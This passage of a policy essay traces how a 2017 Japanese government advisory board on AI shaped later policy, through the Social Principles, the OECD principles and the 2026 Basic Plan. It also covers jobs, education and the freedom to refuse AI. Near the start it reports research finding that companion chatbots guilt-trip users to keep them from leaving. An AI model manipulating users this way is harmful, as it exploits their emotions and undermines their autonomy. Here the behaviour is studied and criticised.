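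Later research supports some of this concern. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

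*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app replied with a tactic to keep the user there, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In the study's experiments, such replies made people stay longer. So a user can know that the companion is a machine and still not notice that it is trying to keep them there.

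The board suggested technology to monitor a chatbot's effect on the user's emotions and prevent dependence. Monitoring would mean analysing some of a person's most private conversations, but a company needs no extra data to stop its chatbot from making users feel guilty about leaving. In another of the board's scenes, a user realises how many personal troubles they have told a chatbot, and the board asked whether the developer could use what the user said for training.

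### The freedom to say no

The board wanted people to decide whether to use AI according to their own beliefs, and in the January draft it also suggested a way for them to have their data erased. But according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the fifth meeting, Arai pointed out that consumers cannot tell which services contain AI. This makes it hard for them to refuse it.

The board considered limiting drivers with dementia to cars with driver assistance, a rule that would test this freedom. Drivers who dislike AI would formally still have a choice, because they could stop driving. They might then be able to take the train in central Tokyo, but in a village without a bus they might have to stay at home. The car may also cost too much, so the board thought society might need to share the expense.

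Japan has since introduced a voluntary version. Since May 2022, drivers have been able to apply for a licence limited to cars with approved safety features such as automatic braking. This leaves drivers free to refuse, but it does little about those who do not notice their own decline.

This freedom is harder to protect when people lose it for reasons other than a law. In a scene about shopping, one person easily and cheaply orders made-to-fit shoes, shirts and furniture from online services that use AI. The person's grandmother cannot use these services. She depends on shops with human staff, which offer little choice, charge high prices and are closing.

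If one of them costs 10 million yen a year to run and has 1,000 regular customers, each must contribute 10,000 yen on average. If 800 customers move online and the costs stay the same, the other 200 must contribute 50,000 yen each, and the shop will probably close. The grandmother then loses her freedom not to use AI because the 800 freely chose to move online, even though nobody forced her to use it.

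Here the freedom to refuse AI conflicts with the AI divide. If the government only bans forcing people to use AI, those who depend on the older service can still lose it, as they could with the conventional taxi. If it guarantees an alternative, somebody has to pay for a service that ever fewer people use. Preserving every shop would be unreasonable, but the case for keeping a human counter or a telephone line is much stronger at a clinic, a bank or a public office.

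The remedy also depends on why someone avoids AI. Lessons may be enough for someone who would like to use it, but someone who objects to it needs an alternative. There may be little time to arrange either, since the first policy section of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is titled "Accelerating AI Deployment".

### Jobs and the distribution of income

Some members thought AI would replace jobs in the middle of the pay scale, leaving creative work that few people can do and badly paid work that many people can do but AI cannot. Others thought unemployment would not rise, because new jobs would appear. They argued from history that unemployment depends on how good macroeconomic policy is, not on new technology. The annex also includes a comment that macroeconomic policy works in the short term, whereas technological unemployment is a long-term, structural problem.

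The first two views can both be true, because one is about pay and the other about the number of jobs. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 30 earn 8 million yen a year, 40 earn 5 million and 30 earn 3 million. AI then eliminates the middle group's jobs. Ten of these workers move into the top group and 30 into the bottom group, while pay at the top rises to 10 million. All 100 still have jobs, and average pay has risen from 5.3 to 5.8 million yen. But 30 people each earn 2 million yen a year less, and a policy that keeps everyone employed does not make up that loss.

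Some members expected more income to go to the owners of capital and less to workers, so they proposed higher taxes on capital. They also suggested a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to reduce inequality and maintain demand for what AI would help produce.

Little of this remained after the material was condensed. The January table lists basic income as an example under factory work. In the column of common issues, the board asked more vaguely whether "some" macroeconomic policy or safety net was needed and how to share the gains fairly. Taxes on capital do not appear. The board's first task for the government was to help people acquire the skills to move between jobs, and the final report kept this emphasis on retraining and labour mobility.

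Retraining would have mixed results in the board's example. A food company employee plans purchases and production based on how products sell. AI forecasts increasingly outperform the employee's plans, and the company proposes a different job at lower pay. In a November 2016 paper for NIRA, Arai, Yanagawa and Ouchi argued that AI needs large amounts of data and a "right answer" that people have clearly defined. Sales forecasting has both, since each day's sales show how accurate the forecast was.

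The planner could retrain for an occupation that is short of workers. This is a sensible response to the board's fear that unemployment and labour shortages would occur together if people could not move to the new work. Becoming a care worker, for example, would reduce both unemployment and the shortage, but the new job may pay less than the old one. One member also asked who should pay the cost of changing jobs, and the draft contained no answer.

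Ouchi was enthusiastic about AI but wanted policy to assume a fairly pessimistic scenario for jobs. He thought companies were too complacent, and that employment and education policy should work together. Planning for the pessimistic scenario seems prudent. If job losses are small, the government will have paid for some unnecessary training, but workers who lose their jobs before help exists may never recover their former income.

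In 2026, Japanese workers are still uneasy about AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes surveys in which workers report high anxiety about losing their jobs to AI, and suggests that the country's bleak economic outlook is one cause. These surveys do not measure how many workers have lost jobs to AI. In a lecture on 22 May 2026, Yanagawa said that AI agents could now automate office work, but that society still decides how far to use them.

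### Teaching what AI cannot do

The board proposed finding out what current AI could not do and designing the school curriculum around that evidence. Its draft listed four abilities: understanding meaning deeply, imagining unfamiliar things from one's own experience, discovering which problems need solving, and communicating to work together. People taught this way would differ from AI as much as possible and could use it for creative work.

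Arai favoured this plan partly because of her project's program for taking university entrance exams. The program had scored in the top fifth of candidates, high enough for admission to several well-known private universities. At the last meeting, she said that it only looked clever. If a program could beat most candidates without understanding, schools had good reason to ask whether their pupils understood what they read.

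The plan's weakness is its timing. A child who started primary school in April 2017 will normally finish high school in March 2029. The education ministry published a new national curriculum a week after the board's report, but primary schools did not fully adopt it until 2020, and high schools began only in 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November. By late 2026, general-purpose models can explain a difficult text, suggest research problems and take part in a long discussion. People still dispute whether these models understand what they write, but that may not matter to employers who use them for tasks such as summarising contracts.

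Of the four abilities, imagination based on one's own experience is probably the one AI still most clearly lacks, because a model has no childhood or working life to draw on. The others are still worth teaching, but no longer because AI lacks them. If a curriculum had been based on what AI could not do in 2017, much of the evidence for it would have been out of date before its first pupils finished school.

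In the same paragraph of the draft, the board had the better idea of asking what children need to learn for their development even if AI can do it, and which abilities people ought to keep. Its scenes suggest some reasons that still apply when AI improves. A driver used to assistance may suddenly have to take over when it fails. Small workshops that once made parts for Japan's H2 rocket may find no successors if machines can copy their work, and then nobody will know how to invent a new method.

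Japan's education ministry now faces the same question. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel to Discuss AI Use in Education* (2026), the education minister, Yohei Matsumoto, asked an advisory council in August 2026 to discuss the five-year education programme that starts in fiscal 2028, and the council will consider how schools should use AI. Concern is growing that pupils who rely on AI too much will have fewer opportunities to think and decide for themselves. A pupil who has AI write an essay misses the practice of writing it, however good the essay is, so the council cannot decide how schools should use AI by listing what AI still does badly.

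## What the report recommended and what policy followed

The board was a *kondankai*, an informal advisory group. It could not order the education ministry to redesign a curriculum, and it did not try to give orders to anyone. According to Cabinet Office minutes of the last meeting, Shimpo pointed out that the board was neither a formal council nor a strategy committee and asked the other members to present the report as the start of a discussion. Shimpo thought this informality had allowed the members to discuss such a wide range of subjects.

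### Advice without deadlines

In the closing chapter of the January draft, the board addressed researchers and developers, government bodies, companies, educators and ordinary users. It hoped they would treat the issues as their own, keep discussing them in concrete terms and act appropriately. The draft was about 21,000 characters long, and the secretariat estimated that anyone could read it in an hour or two. The details were in more than 120 pages of appendices.

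The headings of the final report, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, assign some tasks to specific groups. Individuals should prepare for changes in their jobs, and companies for changes in employment. The state should encourage the use of AI and help workers move between jobs through its education and employment policies. Educators should teach people to use AI properly and develop the abilities that only humans have. The public should discuss which values people can share and how free they should be to use or avoid AI.

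The board set no deadlines or budgets in the draft and made no ministry responsible for following up. The final headings are just as general. Some members wanted more. Wakatabe asked for a few agreed policy proposals, and mentioned competition, regulation and industrial policy as well as jobs and schools. Harayama replied that making specific proposals to ministries was difficult at that stage. The communications ministry and others had already begun their own discussions, with several board members taking part. She offered to describe what ministries should bear in mind, without telling them which policies to adopt.

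It is hard to tell whether a ministry has followed advice this general. A ministry asked to give retraining more thought could comply just by holding a meeting. If the board had asked it to retrain 50,000 people by 2020, anyone could have checked whether it did.

### What the board asked of researchers

The report made more specific requests of researchers. Its first research heading covers professional ethics, accountability and "visualisation" (making a system's workings visible). In the January draft, the board wanted researchers to follow guidelines like those the communications ministry was preparing. A footnote in the final report mentions institutional review boards, the committees that check research on human subjects before it starts. No such committee reviewed the social media experiment on users' emotions in advance, because a company ran it for its own purposes.

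The second heading covers security, privacy protection, controllability and transparency. According to University Journal Online, the board wanted researchers to take care that AI did not get out of control. This is compatible with its view that superintelligence was a remote prospect, because even a simple factory robot is out of control if it keeps running after someone presses its stop button.

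Transparency caused the most argument. In its draft, the board linked transparency to liability, because a court can hardly divide responsibility for an accident if nobody can find out how the system reached its decision. Hashimoto thought this was too narrow. A step-by-step record of the computer's calculations may not explain the decision to the people affected, and Hashimoto wanted social scientists to help work out what would. Arai answered that one could ask companies for some transparency about their own products, but not for an account of everything that might happen once other people connected those products to something else.

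The final heading contains only the word "transparency", so a developer could satisfy it by providing a record of calculations. An engineer investigating a crash needs that record, but a person refused a loan could read the same kind of record and still not know what to change or whom to complain to.

The board also wanted accurate public information about AI, and joint research in which scholars from the humanities and social sciences learned about the technology and worked with engineers. An education ministry official told the last meeting that a public programme worth several hundred million yen to fund such work had received 67 proposals and accepted 11, five for three years and six for one. Ema won a grant to build a prototype system for gathering feedback while researchers were still developing a technology. Shimpo won one to design future social institutions in discussion with the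 people concerned. A specialist in Aristotle received a one-year grant to clarify the concept of responsibility, starting from ancient Greece.

The official described the programme as a way to take up the board's proposals. But the funders had chosen these projects in November 2016, four months before the board published its report, so the report could at most have influenced later rounds.

Under the last research heading, on diversity, the draft called for long-term basic research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and for open data and open science. Openness can conflict with the board's other requests, and the board did not say which should take priority. A hospital that publishes detailed patient records helps researchers but may expose its patients, and a laboratory that publishes a tool for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Matsuo told the last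 meeting that discussions of cybersecurity always start by assuming that somebody has bad intentions, but that the board had been vague about this.

### The communications ministry's principles

Much of this list came from the communications ministry. Its study group on networked AI published an interim report in April 2016. At the end of that month, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight draft principles for AI research to G7 ministers in Takamatsu. They were transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability.

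The board first met a month later. Its final report cites the eight principles in a footnote, and six of them, all but safety and user assistance, also appear in its research headings. When "controllability" or "accountability" appears in a later Japanese document, the term is therefore better attributed to the ministry than to the board.

The ministry then continued on its own, adding a ninth principle, collaboration, about enabling AI systems to work together. In June 2017, *報告書2017（案）*, a draft report by the ministry's expert conference (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議), combined proposed guidelines for developers with an assessment of AI's effects on the economy and society. The ministry published the guidelines in July as a non-binding proposal for international discussion.

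The two groups knew about each other. A Cabinet Office official had observed the ministry's study group, and the ministry published slides about the board that the Cabinet Office had prepared in November 2016. A chart in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), a set of economy ministry slides, traces Japan's guidelines for AI businesses back through the Social Principles to the communications ministry's guidelines of July 2017. The chart does not include the board's report, although the board had published it four months before those guidelines.

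### From the board to the Social Principles

The best evidence of the report's influence is a later document that cites it. Later work by people from the board is also some evidence. Similar ideas alone are weak evidence, because so many groups were writing about the same problems. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents, including the board's report, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They found transparency, or something close to it, in 73 of them, so a later call for transparency doesn't show that its writers had read the Japanese report.

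The government intended to use the report. At the board's last meeting, Yosuke Tsuruho, the minister for science and technology policy, said the board's results would go into the innovation strategy for 2017 and lead to detailed work in the ministries. The cabinet adopted that strategy in June. Tsuruho spoke months before it was finished, so his promise is not evidence of what the report changed.

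The link to the Social Principles is better documented. The council that drafted them first met on 8 May 2018. According to 内閣府's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the Cabinet Office's minutes, an official gave the members a summary of the board's report, went through its issues, and said that the council's discussion should draw on work already done in Japan.

The council's terms of reference named three sources for members to draw on: the communications ministry's draft guidelines, the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and principles then under discussion at Keidanren, the main business federation. They omitted the 2017 report, which is surprising because the Cabinet Office had run the board that wrote it and was now running the council. One possible reason is that the council had to write principles, and the other three groups were also writing principles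 or guidelines, while the board had mostly written questions.

The board and the council had some people in common. Matsuo sat on the council from the start, and Cabinet Office minutes show that Ema had joined by October 2018. Later minutes show that both were still members in December 2020. Two senior officials from the board's secretariat, Yoshio Yamawaki and Hideo Shindo, also attended the council's first meeting. But Matsuo came as head of the Japan Deep Learning Association and chair of the AI society's ethics committee, and presented that society's guidelines. The council's chair, Osamu Sudo, also chaired the communications ministry's conference, so the ministry's link to the council was at least as strong as the board's.

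The Japanese government adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* on 29 March 2019. The seven principles cover human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The introduction presents AI as a way to deal with an ageing population, labour shortages and rural depopulation, much as the board had done. Under the first principle, people should decide for themselves how to use AI. They should not depend on it too much, and nobody should misuse it to manipulate their decisions. The board had named both dangers in its report's headings.

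The principle of fair competition probably came from the council rather than the report. Wakatabe had mentioned competition policy to the board, but it did not become a heading, whereas several members complained at the council's first meeting about the dominance of American and Chinese companies. Following a subject through the meetings is a better test of a principle's origin than comparing finished texts. Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* does this for the Social Principles by applying quantitative text analysis to the minutes of the eight drafting sessions in 2018.

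### The OECD and the G20

The official who summarised the report in 2018 said the board had meant it to help the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that was then discussing AI principles. Harayama had also spoken about the board's work to ministers at a forum in Kyoto and at a Royal Society workshop in London, and in January 2017 the secretariat gave foreign embassies in Tokyo an English version of the table.

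The communications ministry was more directly involved in international policy. In April 2016 it proposed that the G7 develop AI principles with the OECD's help, and that November it held a forum with the OECD. A year later an OECD committee started work on a formal recommendation. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and in June the G20, chaired by Japan, adopted principles based on them.

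The government also wanted the Social Principles to contribute to these talks. But it adopted them less than two months before the OECD adopted its own principles, and the OECD's expert group had finished its proposal in February. The final Japanese text came too late to shape that proposal, although Japanese officials and experts could have passed on its ideas earlier. Transparency, security and accountability appear in both the OECD principles and the board's headings, but all three were already on the ministry's 2016 list. The board may have helped to spread these ideas, but the documented link to the OECD is through the ministry.

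### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plans

In May 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* kept the Social Principles as a base for policy on generative AI. The council, which Matsuo chaired, wanted developers, providers and users to assess risks themselves first, and the government to help build a further framework where necessary.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It gives responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions, businesses and the public, a list close to the board's list of readers. The government can investigate cases of harm and advise companies, but the Act contains no fines. The Act also requires a Basic Plan for the whole government, which the board never had. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025.

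Seven weeks earlier, Harayama, Ema and Matsuo sat together on the government's AI expert panel, which Matsuo chaired. Hideo Fuseda, who had presented papers to the board as a Cabinet Office official and now headed a bureau at the communications ministry, attended as an observer. According to Cabinet Office minutes, Harayama, the board's former chair, wanted to add dependence, emotional manipulation and effects on mental health to the risks in the draft plan. The board had warned about dependence and manipulation in 2017. This time she also asked for concrete measures to develop human abilities, led by the education ministry. Her requests are the clearest continuity between the board and current policy.

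Harayama got part of what she wanted. The opening chapter of the Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (July 2026) mentions "excessive dependence on AI" but not emotional manipulation. The two chapters that explain the plan's basis cite the Act, the first plan and the Social Principles, but not the board's report, so any influence the report had on those chapters would be indirect.

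The table compares the board's final headings with later wording.

| Subject | Board, 2017 | Social Principles, 2019 | Second Basic Plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI | A changing relationship between people and machines | People decide how to use AI | An "appropriate division of roles" |
| Responsibility | Make clear who is responsible for accidents | Developers, providers and users share responsibility | Clarify the "locus of responsibility" |
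| Inequality | Deal with the AI divide, unequal costs and discrimination | Avoid leaving people without information or technology | Remove gaps in use by age and region |
| Dependence | Deal with dependence and other new social problems | Avoid depending on AI too much | Recognise "excessive dependence on AI" as a concern |
| Abilities | Develop abilities that only humans have | Teach AI, mathematics and data science widely | Improve "people skills and humanness" |

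The entries on responsibility concern different situations, though they sound alike. The board was mainly thinking about who should pay after a crash. In 2026 the government was worried about AI agents that make and carry out decisions for an organisation, and wanted the organisation to establish who is responsible for them.

The board chose human abilities that AI lacked, whereas the government wants people to have the abilities on the 2026 list so that they can "make decisions, act, and live as human beings". Those abilities are creativity, critical thinking, judgement, adaptability and communication.

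The board's report and the second plan differ most on the freedom to refuse AI. The board wanted to protect that freedom, while the plan aims for a society in which almost all citizens use AI routinely. The government can pursue both goals only if almost everyone wants to use AI or it is willing to miss its target. The plan also has stronger government backing than the report. It names the ministries responsible for coordinating policies, and by July 2026 the government was providing AI tools for 180,000 of its employees.

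### The case for soft guidance and the case against it

The best reason for soft guidance is that AI changes quickly. At the drafting council's first meeting, just over a year after the board had finished, the AI researcher Koichi Hori said that some of the ministries' reports were already becoming dated. Hori's example was the advice to develop abilities that only humans have, since nobody could say for long which abilities those were. A law requiring schools to follow that advice would have been harder to correct than a report. Hori also thought that more than one kind of society was desirable, which is a good reason not to settle everything at once.

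The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya warned the same meeting about the opposite danger. If a new technology has no rules and an unexpected risk appears, the public may demand very strict ones, which are hard to loosen later. He gave the example of drones. In April 2015 officials found one on the roof of the prime minister's office, and by December a revised Aviation Act restricted where people could fly them. Ohya thought that making light rules in time could prevent a panicked overreaction. On this argument, a few firm rules from the start might have helped innovation.

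Further discussion cannot settle every question the board left open. Someone has to choose an automated car's priorities, pay for a worker's retraining, or keep a staffed counter open for customers who cannot use AI. People may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about who should bear these burdens. The board had no authority to decide such cases, but it could have named the ministry that did and suggested a date for a decision.

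Non-binding guidance also needs some way to make companies follow it. At the November 2025 panel, Ema proposed rewards for companies that govern their AI well, much as some investors favour firms with good environmental and social records. Another member, Naoto Ikegai, wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed its guidance. Ema's rewards would probably work for a large manufacturer that needs investors and cares about its reputation. They would do less to deter a small company that sells a manipulative chatbot through an app store and can start again under another name.
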